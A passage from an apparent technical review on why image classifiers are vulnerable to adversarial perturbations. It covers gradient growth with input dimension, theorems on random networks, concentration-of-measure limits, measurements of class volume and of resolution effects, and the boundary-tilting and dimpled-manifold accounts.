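ε · n · (1/√n) = ε√n

At the standard budget of 8/255, this gives:

| Type of picture | Inputs n | Attacker's shift, ε√n | Typical shift from noise, ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 784 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.03 |

With random weights of size 1/√n and inputs between 0 and 1, the original score typically stays below 1 even as n grows, because its positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The attacker's advantage therefore grows with √n, which is slower than in the original argument.

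The growth depends on how the budget is defined. These weights form a vector of length 1, so the attacker's shift equals the Euclidean length of the change. A fixed ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would therefore give a shift of 0.5 for pictures of any size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that an ℓ2 budget should grow with √n, because larger pictures are longer vectors and a fixed change would become fainter relative to them. With that adjustment, the √n growth appears under every common norm.

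### From one neuron to a deep network

For a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of the weights. If the gradient stays roughly constant within the budget, the largest rise in the loss is

ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

where the ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, at initialisation, this sum grows as √d, where d is the input dimension, for a broad class of networks. It makes little difference how many layers they have or how the layers connect.

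In the proof, the slope of the output with respect to each input is a sum over all the paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Adding neurons creates more paths but also makes the initial weights smaller, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each of the d inputs therefore has a slope of about 1/√d in size, and these sizes add up to about √d.

This requires several assumptions:

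- Each ReLU switches off half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path passes through the same layer twice.
- Weights average zero, with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- Every input has the same pattern of connections to the output.

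Standard initialisation satisfies the theorem's conditions on the weights, and its other conditions nearly hold for ordinary image networks. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, which add shortcuts that skip layers. Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean, makes the gradients smaller than the theorem predicts.

The assumptions about the weights no longer hold after training, so the group tested whether the growth still occurs in trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, then trained a separate network for each size. The networks had very similar designs and the same number of parameters. Copying pixels adds inputs without adding information, so the classification task stayed the same.

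After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, where d is the number of inputs, and vulnerability rose with it. The largest pictures have 64 times as many inputs as the smallest, so their predicted norm is eight times as large. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was the same at every size.

These networks could have done better by averaging each block of copied pixels and then classifying the original small picture. On the largest pictures, each of the 64 copies would then have 1/64 of the original pixel's slope, and the sum of the slopes would be the same as before. Ordinary training didn't produce this solution, but adversarial training with PGD came close. As the training attacks grew stronger, vulnerability depended less on dimension and finally not at all, though by then accuracy had begun to fall. Networks at all four sizes could reach about the same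 combinations of accuracy and vulnerability.

High resolution can even help. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment on about 80,000 ImageNet pictures of 256×256 pixels, this time shrinking them. After ordinary training, vulnerability again depended on dimension. But after adversarial training, networks did much better on the full-size pictures than on the shrunken ones, presumably because the extra pixels now carried real detail.

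These tests used very small budgets. In the experiments on picture size, the attacker could change each value by up to 0.08% of the range, which is about a fortieth of the standard CIFAR-10 budget and too small for an image file to record. A linear approximation works best over such short distances. In a separate experiment at 0.5% of the range, vulnerability closely followed the average size of the gradient across networks trained in several ways. The results are good evidence that large gradients cause errors when the changes to a picture are very small, but weaker evidence about larger changes.

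During training, the gradients shrank on the training pictures but grew on the test pictures, and the gap widened with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks may revert to something like their initial gradients away from the training data.

### Theorems about random networks

Other researchers have proved how close the decision boundary lies to an input in untrained networks with random weights. These networks output a single number, and its sign gives the predicted class.

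In the linear case, a random weight vector w in a space with many dimensions d is almost perpendicular to any given input x. The output w·x is therefore typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, far below the ‖w‖‖x‖ it would reach if the two vectors were parallel. The distance from x to the boundary is the output divided by ‖w‖, or about ‖x‖/√d.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, express the key condition for a general network f as

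‖∇f(x)‖ · ‖x‖ ≫ |f(x)|

If the gradient hardly changes along the way, a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ brings the output to zero, and a slightly longer step reverses its sign. The condition makes this step much shorter than the input.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) analysed random two-layer networks in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. They scaled the input to length √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1. The output and the length of the gradient are then both around 1, whatever the dimension. For smooth networks, moving the input one unit changes the gradient by only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so the gradient stays nearly constant over the short distance to the decision boundary. A single gradient step of roughly constant length is enough to change the network's answer.

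The size of that step relative to the input is about a constant times 1/√d, where 1/√d is 1.8% for CIFAR-10 and 0.26% for ImageNet. The proof also covers ReLU networks, whose slopes jump at every border between linear regions. These jumps have little effect on the gradient over the whole step, so a network can cross many regions and still behave almost linearly.

The theorems have gradually covered more kinds of network. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, and showed that many small gradient steps would find an adversarial perturbation. Bubeck and colleagues covered wide two-layer networks, and Bartlett and colleagues covered networks with any fixed number of layers and a large range of widths. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*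 (2022) then removed the limits on width.

These networks are all fully connected, so every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Image classifiers more often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at each position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples too. The proof relies on the fact that applying the same rotation to the vector of values at every position leaves the statistics of a random network unchanged. It shows that a misclassified input exists nearby but gives no method for finding it.

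In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that, for typical inputs, one gradient step changes the network's answer with a probability of at least 95%. The step's size relative to the input is about 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. A much smaller step would not work in general, because even a random linear classifier usually needs one of that size. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how much the layers can widen, and a smooth alternative to ReLU.

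The theorem also requires the number of values at each position to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions. A colour photograph has three values per pixel at every resolution, so the theorem doesn't directly describe what happens when a photograph's resolution increases.

### What random networks leave open

Daniely and Schacham stress that their theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including tasks that some other classifier could perform robustly. They consider these tasks the interesting ones because people recognise pictures without being fooled by such changes. On this account, the vulnerability comes from the network rather than the data.

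But a random network hasn't learned any task, so its answers are unrelated to the true labels. The theorems therefore show only that a small change alters the answer, not that it makes a correct answer wrong. Training also changes both sides of the key condition. It rewards high scores for the right class, which can move pictures further from the boundary, and it reshapes the gradient. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear and are vulnerable for the same reason.

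There is some evidence that small input changes can cause errors in trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd digits from even ones, using inputs scaled to a length of 28. The theory predicts an error at a distance of around 1, and for most of the 1,000 digits they tested, gradient descent found one within a few units. This agrees with the growth in vulnerability with input dimension that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured after ordinary training, though both experiments used fairly small networks. Daniely also cites proofs for trained networks, but only for those with two layers.

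Adversarial training shows more clearly that networks need not keep the properties they start with. Bubeck and colleagues note that training against one-step attacks can produce a network that resists a single step but fails against many small ones, which a nearly linear network would not do. Bartlett and colleagues describe another training method, by Qin and colleagues, that makes a network robust to one-step attacks while keeping it nearly linear. A linear function with gentle slopes is robust to any perturbation within a small budget. Near-linearity explains why errors are easy to find, but how far they are from the original input depends on how steep the slopes are compared with the score.

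Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the number of layers in a random network grows as a power of the input dimension, the output can become almost constant. Small input changes then can't alter the answer, but the network is also useless as a classifier.

### How much better could a classifier do?

A short distance from an input to the decision boundary is a defect only if another classifier could have a longer one. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared networks with the best possible classifier on artificial tasks where they could calculate both distances.

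In the simplest task, there are d training inputs, each with d random coordinates and its own class. The inputs are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest training input tolerates any change up to about half that distance, or 0.7√d. The network it is compared with gives a score of 1 to the correct class of each training input and 0 to every other class. With high probability, an attacker can fool this network with a change whose size doesn't depend on d. The network is therefore only about 1/√d as robust as the best possible classifier.

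The reason is easiest to see in a linear network. The score for class A has to be zero on all the training inputs from other classes. Those d − 1 inputs span every direction but one, so the score can respond only to the direction perpendicular to them all. The training input for class A has a length of about √d, but its component in that direction is typically only about 1. An attacker can remove this component and leave the rest of the input almost unchanged. The network bases its decision on a small part of the information that separates the classes, which Gao and colleagues call feature compression.

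They also argue that the gap between random noise and a tailored attack cannot explain why networks are fragile. In their example, the best classifier tolerates random changes of size about d but tailored ones of only about √d, while the network tolerates random changes of about √d and tailored ones of only a constant size. Both classifiers are therefore √d times as sensitive to a tailored change as to a random one. The linear argument explains why random noise rarely causes errors, but this is equally true of a classifier that is as robust as possible. Gao and colleagues explain the network's extra fragility mainly by the direction of the gradient, whereas Simon-Gabriel and colleagues emphasise its size.

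The theorem is too narrow to justify the phrase "the root cause" in the paper's title, because photographs are not random points with one class each, and trained networks don't give scores of exactly 1 and 0. The group has extended the analysis to nonlinear networks and much larger numbers of training inputs, and reports that experiments on trained networks, including some trained on ImageNet, match the theory. The proofs show that a gap of √d is possible on some tasks. The size of the gap for photographs is unknown, because nobody can calculate the best possible classifier for them in the same way.

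## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Several theorems from 2018 limit how robust any classifier can be, whatever its design or training. If the inputs are spread widely enough through a high-dimensional space, nearly all of them must have an adversarial example nearby. The theorems rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of nearly all points in many high-dimensional spaces to lie close to any set of substantial size.

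### How a small error region gets close to everything

This tendency is weak on an ordinary globe. If the globe's radius is 1, the northern half plus a border strip 0.1 wide covers about 55% of the surface. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, half the sphere plus the same strip leaves out fewer than one point in 60 million. The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√3072, or 0.018. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly every point is close to the equator.

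The half can have any shape, because among all sets that cover half the sphere, the hemisphere gains the least area from an added strip. Mathematicians call this kind of result an isoperimetric inequality.

A good classifier is wrong on far less than half of its inputs. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that a small error region is enough. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of them. On the sphere in n dimensions,

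α(b) ≤ √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)b²/2)

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, and choose b so that α(b) is below 1%. The proof then takes two steps:

1. Suppose that no more than half of all inputs were within b of an error. The remaining inputs would make up at least half, so all but α(b) of the space would lie within b of them. The part left over would be smaller than 1%, too small to hold all the errors, so some error would lie within b of an input that was supposed to be farther away. This is a contradiction, so more than half of all inputs are within b of an error.
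2. These inputs now form a set containing more than half of the total. A second step of length b therefore reaches all but α(b) of the space.

By this formula, α(b) is below 1% at b = 0.052 on the 3,072-dimensional sphere. If a classifier is 99% accurate, at least 99% of inputs therefore lie within 0.104 (about a tenth of the radius) of an error, wherever the errors are.

The theorem covers any space in which α shrinks quickly, such as inputs whose coordinates vary independently. There, an attacker needs to change only about √n of the n values. For a classifier with a 1% error rate, the inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use implies that 99% of inputs can be misclassified after changing at most 169 of 3,072 values, each by any amount. With 150,528 values, it takes at most 1,178 changes, which is less than 1% of the values. These figures don't apply to photographs, because neighbouring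 pixels are far from independent.

In *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2018) proved a similar result for a broad family of smooth distributions, including bell-shaped ones. For these distributions, an attacker can fool any imperfect classifier with changes slightly larger than the natural random variation within a class. Both theorems use the error-region definition, so neither applies to a perfect classifier.

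### A task where the limit can be checked

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this kind of limit on an artificial task. A network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on another 20 million. The researchers then ran PGD but kept each altered point on its original sphere, so that its true class could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

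They proved that the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where p is the classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a normal distribution lies below. For 99% accuracy it is 2.33, which gives a distance of 0.10 in 500 dimensions. To double that distance, a classifier would have to cut its errors from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

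Three networks of very different sizes all came close to this limit, so their errors were about as far away as their accuracy allowed. But the errors were avoidable, because a network built from squared terms, which suit this task, learned a perfect boundary from unlimited training data and had no adversarial examples. With only a million training points, the same design made no errors in 20 million random tests, but its boundary was still wrong along most axes, and PGD could find errors.

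### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied similar geometry to real networks by asking how often they misclassify noisy pictures. Suppose that the decision boundary near a picture is flat, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the picture across. That part is a single number with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. If a share μ of the noisy copies crosses the boundary, its distance from the original picture is

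d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, away. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is 0.17 in three dimensions, less than the distance to the boundary, but 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture. Such a picture could therefore keep its label under 99% of random changes of length 5.5 and still be misclassified after a change less than one-twentieth as long, which is within the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

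Real decision boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they measured the noise level that produced 1% errors and the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most results were close to the formula's prediction. In one ImageNet example, a network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of an image for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest "poodle" error would be 0.246 away, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. Both distances are far smaller than the typical length of the noise, which was about 31. An untargeted attack found a different error at 0.024, so the prediction for one wrong class can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

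An exact theorem for noisy pictures holds for a decision boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets at least 1% of the noisy copies of a picture wrong, at least half of those copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as the theorem allows. The networks tested were already close to this limit, so they could not become much more robust on noisy pictures without making fewer errors in noise. The theorem doesn't apply to the clean original, where the link between robustness and errors in noise has only been observed. An adversarially trained digit classifier was an exception to that link. Its boundary was far from flat, so it could resist small changes without doing any better in noise.

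These results help explain why adversarial examples are so close to ordinary pictures, but they don't explain why networks misclassify noisy pictures that people can read. Training on noisy pictures doesn't fully solve the problem. A CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with noise of up to σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its training pictures but 77.5% on new ones, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on clean pictures.

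### Limits for perfect classifiers

A second group of theorems uses the prediction-change definition and applies even to a classifier that is never wrong on natural inputs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that pictures come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a list of d random, normally distributed numbers into an image. Suppose the generator never stretches distances by more than a factor L, and no class accounts for more than half of the pictures. Then the share of pictures that change label within a distance η is at least

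1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²)

At η = 2L, this is 83%. If the data are scaled so that a picture's length is typically about √d, a generator with d = 100 and L = 1 would produce pictures of length about 10, and a change of length 2 would be enough to change the classification of most of them.

Fawzi and colleagues estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 using a trained generator with 100 random inputs (d = 100). By this estimate, a quarter of pictures must change label under a change no larger than 10% of the picture's own length. The corresponding figure was about 0.02% for ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The limit would therefore allow a classifier about 50 times as robust as the best one they tested. The argument also implies that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural pictures cannot come from a very smooth generator with very many random inputs.

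Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, worked directly in the unit cube, where every value lies between 0 and 1. They assumed that the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to the class in question, and that the density of that class is nowhere higher than U. A density of 1 everywhere would mean that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. A random picture from the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

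1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this is a misprint and that the proof gives π.)

For U = 1 and ε = 1, exp(−π)/(2π) is 0.0069, so the probability is at least 99.3%. A change of length 1, spread evenly over all the values in a picture, comes to 4.6 of the 255 colour levels per value in CIFAR-10 and about 0.7 in a standard ImageNet picture. The bound doesn't depend on n, but a change of the same length becomes fainter as the number of values rises.

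U = 1 is an extreme case, because two classes that both filled the cube evenly would be impossible to tell apart. If ten classes divided the cube equally, each would have U = 10 and the bound would still be 93%, though nearly every picture in each class would look like static.

The bound is also much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks, because it must hold for every classifier, including one that only checks whether the first colour value is above 0.5. Changing that classifier's answer never takes an ℓ2 change longer than 0.5, which is tiny compared with the cube's diagonal of 55. But the whole change falls on one value, so the ℓ∞ change can also be as large as 0.5, about 16 times the standard budget of 8/255.

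### Classes that occupy very little space

The weak point of the cube theorem is U. If a class occupies a volume of e^(−λn), its density must reach at least e^(λn) somewhere, because all its probability has to fit into that volume. The bound then becomes at best

1 − exp(λn − πε²) / (2πε)

Unless πε² is about as large as λn, this lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative. A class needs very little structure for this to happen. Suppose that, within a class, each of the 3,072 input values avoids 1% of its range. The class then fits into a volume of 0.99³⁰⁷², and U is at least 2.6 × 10¹³. At ε = 1, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is at most minus 176 billion. The class may still be vulnerable, but the theorem no longer shows that it is.

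Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that if a classifier is robust on most pictures, at least one class must have most of its pictures in an exponentially small part of the space. When the classes are equally common, this is true of all of them. The paper calls such classes "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call them "localized", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure. The result holds because a classifier can be robust to changes of size ε on an input only if the input lies at least ε inside the decision region. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For example, removing a layer 0.01 thick from the surface of a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the volume.

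Small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore added a second condition, that hardly any pictures of one class lie within 2ε of the region another class occupies. A robust classifier then exists. It labels everything within ε of the cat region "cat", does the same for every other class, and fails only on the few pictures where these enlarged regions overlap.

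This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which assumed more spread-out classes. It doesn't show that anyone can learn the robust classifier from a limited set of examples or compute it in a reasonable time.

Shafahi and colleagues had already found signs that the data matter more than the dimension. They enlarged images of handwritten digits to 56×56 by copying pixels, which gave each image 3,136 values, and compared them with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values and also fall into ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Photographs vary more than digits, which consist of simple strokes, and they have a lower U.

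### Measuring concentration in real pictures

Researchers can test whether concentration explains the errors on a particular dataset by searching for the least harmful place to put them, which is a region that contains, say, 1% of the pictures and lies close to as few of the others as possible. Gilmer and colleagues found such a region for handwritten digits at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits allowed errors about five times as far away.

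*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) applied a similar search to ℓ∞ attacks. On digits, with a budget of 0.3, it found that an error rate of about 1.3% need only rise to 8.3% under attack. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 10.7% under attack, which left little room for improvement. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the search found a classifier with an 18.1% error rate under attack. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration*, used a better search to lower that figure to 6.3%, starting from about 5% without an attack. Concentration alone would therefore permit a robust accuracy of at least 93.7%, while the best official RobustBench entry reaches 73.71%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important reason why existing classifiers are vulnerable on such datasets.

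The classifier in these calculations is a hypothetical one that is right everywhere outside the chosen region, and nobody knows whether any training method could produce it. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also objects that the search doesn't use the labels, so it may put the errors where no real classifier would make them. The true limit on robustness could be well below 93.7%, but the cause would then be something other than concentration.

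Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the quantity that matters for the cube theorem, the volume each class occupies. They used three collections:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the classifier must tell which of ten image generators made each one.

For each class, they drew the tightest box around the pictures, aligned with the directions in which the class varies most, and calculated λ from the box's volume. This method requires more pictures than dimensions, so they used pictures between 32×32 and 96×96 pixels and made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals.

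| Average λ per class | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

A λ of 0.80 at 32×32 means that the class fills about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube. This fraction shrinks faster than exponentially as pictures get larger, because λ also rises with resolution. For 32×32 pictures with λ = 0.80, the cube theorem guarantees nothing about changes shorter than about 28, the length of a change that shifts every colour value by half its full range. When the group attacked real networks on pictures of 64×64 and larger, a typical change of 7 colour levels per value or less fooled even the most robust networks on 90% of pictures.

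Most of the pictures were altered copies of a few hundred originals, so the boxes may be smaller than the true classes. But the estimates would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the bound to be useful. The boxes also don't show whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally impossible to establish for real images. The theorems therefore neither rule out robust classifiers for these pictures nor guarantee that they exist.

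### What happens as resolution rises

The group then tested attacks on trained networks. They reduced the images in each of three collections to four sizes, from 64×64 to 400×400, so that the subject stayed the same while the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 480,000. For each collection and size, they trained four network designs in four versions, making 192 networks in total. The versions used no defence, JPEG compression of the input, denoising, or adversarial training.

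The attack was PGD with an ℓ2 step and effectively no budget, and it stopped as soon as the network made an error. They recorded the mean squared change per colour value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. These are the figures for the most robust network at each size, in units of 10⁻⁵:

| Mean squared change | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 | Fall |
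|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.36 | 4.32 | 15 times |
| Food-30 | 31.6 | 14.9 | 8.65 | 5.68 | 6 times |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 | 3.75 | 0.648 | 0.308 | 23 times |

The typical change per value fell from 4.5 colour levels to 1.9 for food, and from 2.1 levels to less than half a level for the AI-generated images. The pattern also held at success rates other than 90%. Adversarial training gave the most robust network in every case except ResynthDB at 400×400. Part of the large fall for VegSeed occurred because the most robust design changed from EfficientNet at 64×64 to ResNet-50 at the larger sizes. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone, the fall was by a factor of 5.6.

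Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension rises. Their measure is an average over the values, however, and the number of values rises 39-fold. The Euclidean length of the whole change is √(n × mean squared change), so it falls only if the average falls by more than 39 times. Converting their figures gives the following lengths:

| Total change | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
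|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

By this measure, the most robust networks needed a larger change at 400×400 than at 64×64. The last ResynthDB figure is uncertain because its network resizes every picture to 224×224. If the group measured the change after resizing, its length was about 0.7 and the total fell slightly.

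The other three designs, which don't resize their inputs in this way, allow a cleaner comparison. On VegSeed and Food-30, the total change rose for all 24 combinations of design and defence. On ResynthDB, it fell for seven of the 12 combinations, including a drop from 0.9 to 0.3 for the adversarially trained MobileNet. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension may matter more when a task depends on weak cues, as telling image generators apart probably does.

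Whether larger pictures are easier to attack therefore depends on how the attack budget is set. The larger seed and food pictures were harder to attack under a fixed ℓ2 budget, but easier under a budget that grows with √n, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recommend.

The size of the effect can be compared with two simple predictions. If the total change needed stayed constant, as it does for the random networks whose gradients grow with dimension, the average would fall by a factor of 39 between 64×64 and 400×400. If the extra pixels were only copies, the best possible classifier would need the same average change at every size. Shafahi and colleagues proved this by showing that a picture enlarged b times along each side tolerates a total change exactly b times as large. In that case, the total would rise by a factor of 6.25. For the most robust networks in the table, it rose by a factor of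 between 1.3 and 2.6, so the results lie between the two predictions.

Input dimension may not fully explain even the fall in the change per input value needed to fool a network. The design that resizes its inputs uses CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, which receives 150,528 numbers whatever the original resolution. Without any defence, the average change needed to fool this network on food images still fell by a factor of 6.5 as the original resolution rose. Something other than the size of the encoder's input must have contributed to this fall, possibly the finer detail in the larger pictures.

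### Does aiming at a particular class cost more?

The earlier theorems concern untargeted attacks. A targeted attack has to reach one particular decision region, which may occupy much less than half of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. If every decision region occupies at least a share V₀ of the cube, the attacker needs an extra distance of at most about

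√( ln(1/V₀) / π )

The extra distance is how far the target region must be expanded to cover half of the cube, after which the usual argument applies. It is 0.86 for V₀ = 1/10 and only 1.48 for V₀ = 1/1,000. Because this distance doesn't depend on n, the extra change per value becomes negligible as pictures get larger.

The proof again depends on a limit on U, but the measured class volumes show that this limit does not hold in practice. It also assumes that every decision region keeps a fixed share of the cube as n grows, and a trained network may not divide the space so evenly.

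In the experiments, targeted attacks were harder than untargeted ones but possible for every pair of classes. At 64×64, they needed a mean squared change 3.5 to 3.8 times as large, averaged over target classes. At 400×400, this ratio fell to 2.3 for VegSeed and 2.6 for Food-30, as the theorem suggests. For ResynthDB, it fell to 2.3 at 128×128 but was 3.9 at the largest size, where the changes were so small that the group considers the ratios less reliable. For the hardest target class in each collection, the ratio at 400×400 was between 3.2 and 6.5.

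### What geometry can explain

The theorems prove that no classifier can be robust when the inputs fill enough of a high-dimensional space, but real photographs fill far too little of it for the proofs to apply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that this geometry alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice.

The rise in vulnerability per pixel was measured on trained networks, so it doesn't depend on any of these proofs. Its cause is still an open question. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments with copied pixels, a classifier that was equally robust per pixel existed at every image size, so the rise there came from ordinary training.

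## How do networks treat inputs unlike any they were trained on?

Natural photographs occupy a tiny part of input space, and training checks a network's answers only there. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. The thin, lower-dimensional region they occupy is called the data manifold. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 pictures, and 216 account for 95%. The other 2,856 directions account for only the remaining 5%, but an attacker can change a picture along them as freely as along the first 216.

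Training barely constrains how a network responds to input changes that never occur in its training data. Suppose that the top-left pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every training picture. A neuron multiplies that pixel by a weight, and the product is 0 whatever the weight is. The loss doesn't depend on the weight, so training leaves it at its random starting value. If an attacker brightens the pixel, that arbitrary weight affects the neuron's output. The same happens with combinations of thousands of pixels that always add up to zero in the training pictures.

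Three accounts of adversarial examples start from this gap. They differ on why the decision boundary ends up so close to the pictures.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, began by questioning the linear explanation. They trained a linear classifier on images of 100×100 pixels. Like the brightness classifier described earlier, it had no adversarial examples, because changing its answer meant visibly turning half of the image grey.

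A two-dimensional drawing illustrates their own explanation. Cats and dogs are points along a horizontal line, with the cats on the left, and a vertical boundary separates them. If the boundary rotates around the point where it crosses the line, every cat stays on the cat side and every dog on the dog side until the boundary lies flat, so accuracy doesn't change before then. But the distance from each point to the boundary shrinks with the cosine of the tilt angle. After a tilt of 80°, that distance is 17% of what it was, and the shortest path across the boundary runs almost vertically, away from the line that holds all the data.

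Real data vary at least a little in most directions, so tilting does change some answers. For normally distributed data, the share of answers that change when the tilt goes from θ₁ to θ₂ is

(1/π) · [ arctan(r · tan θ₂) − arctan(r · tan θ₁) ]

where r is the data's spread along the tilt direction divided by their spread across the untilted boundary. If r is 0.001, tilting from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of answers, although it brings the boundary about six times closer.

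Tanay and Griffin tested whether training produces such tilts by training support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s. These are linear classifiers that look for a wide gap between two classes. They varied the regularisation, a penalty that discourages fitting every quirk of the training data, and compared each trained boundary with that of a classifier that picks whichever class has the closer average image. With strong regularisation, the two boundaries were about 4° apart. With weak regularisation, they were about 83° apart, and the trained classifier's weights came mainly from directions in which the digits hardly vary. This weakly regularised classifier fitted the training digits almost perfectly but did worse on new ones than a moderately regularised classifier. The changes that fooled it were also fainter and looked more like noise.

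Preprocessing could make the tilt far worse. Rescaling every direction to have the same variance before training produced a classifier that got only 1.5% of new digits wrong, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool it. Rounding errors had left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling greatly magnified it.

This account predicts attacks along directions in which the training data vary little, but not along those in which the data don't vary at all. The support vector machines' boundaries never tilted in directions without variation, because there was nothing to overfit. Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks overfit in a similar but nonlinear way.

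### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a different shape for the boundary. They trained a network on clusters of red and blue points arranged like a chessboard on a flat sheet inside a box. The boundary settled close to the whole sheet, with shallow dimples that passed below the red clusters and above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls one might expect between the clusters.

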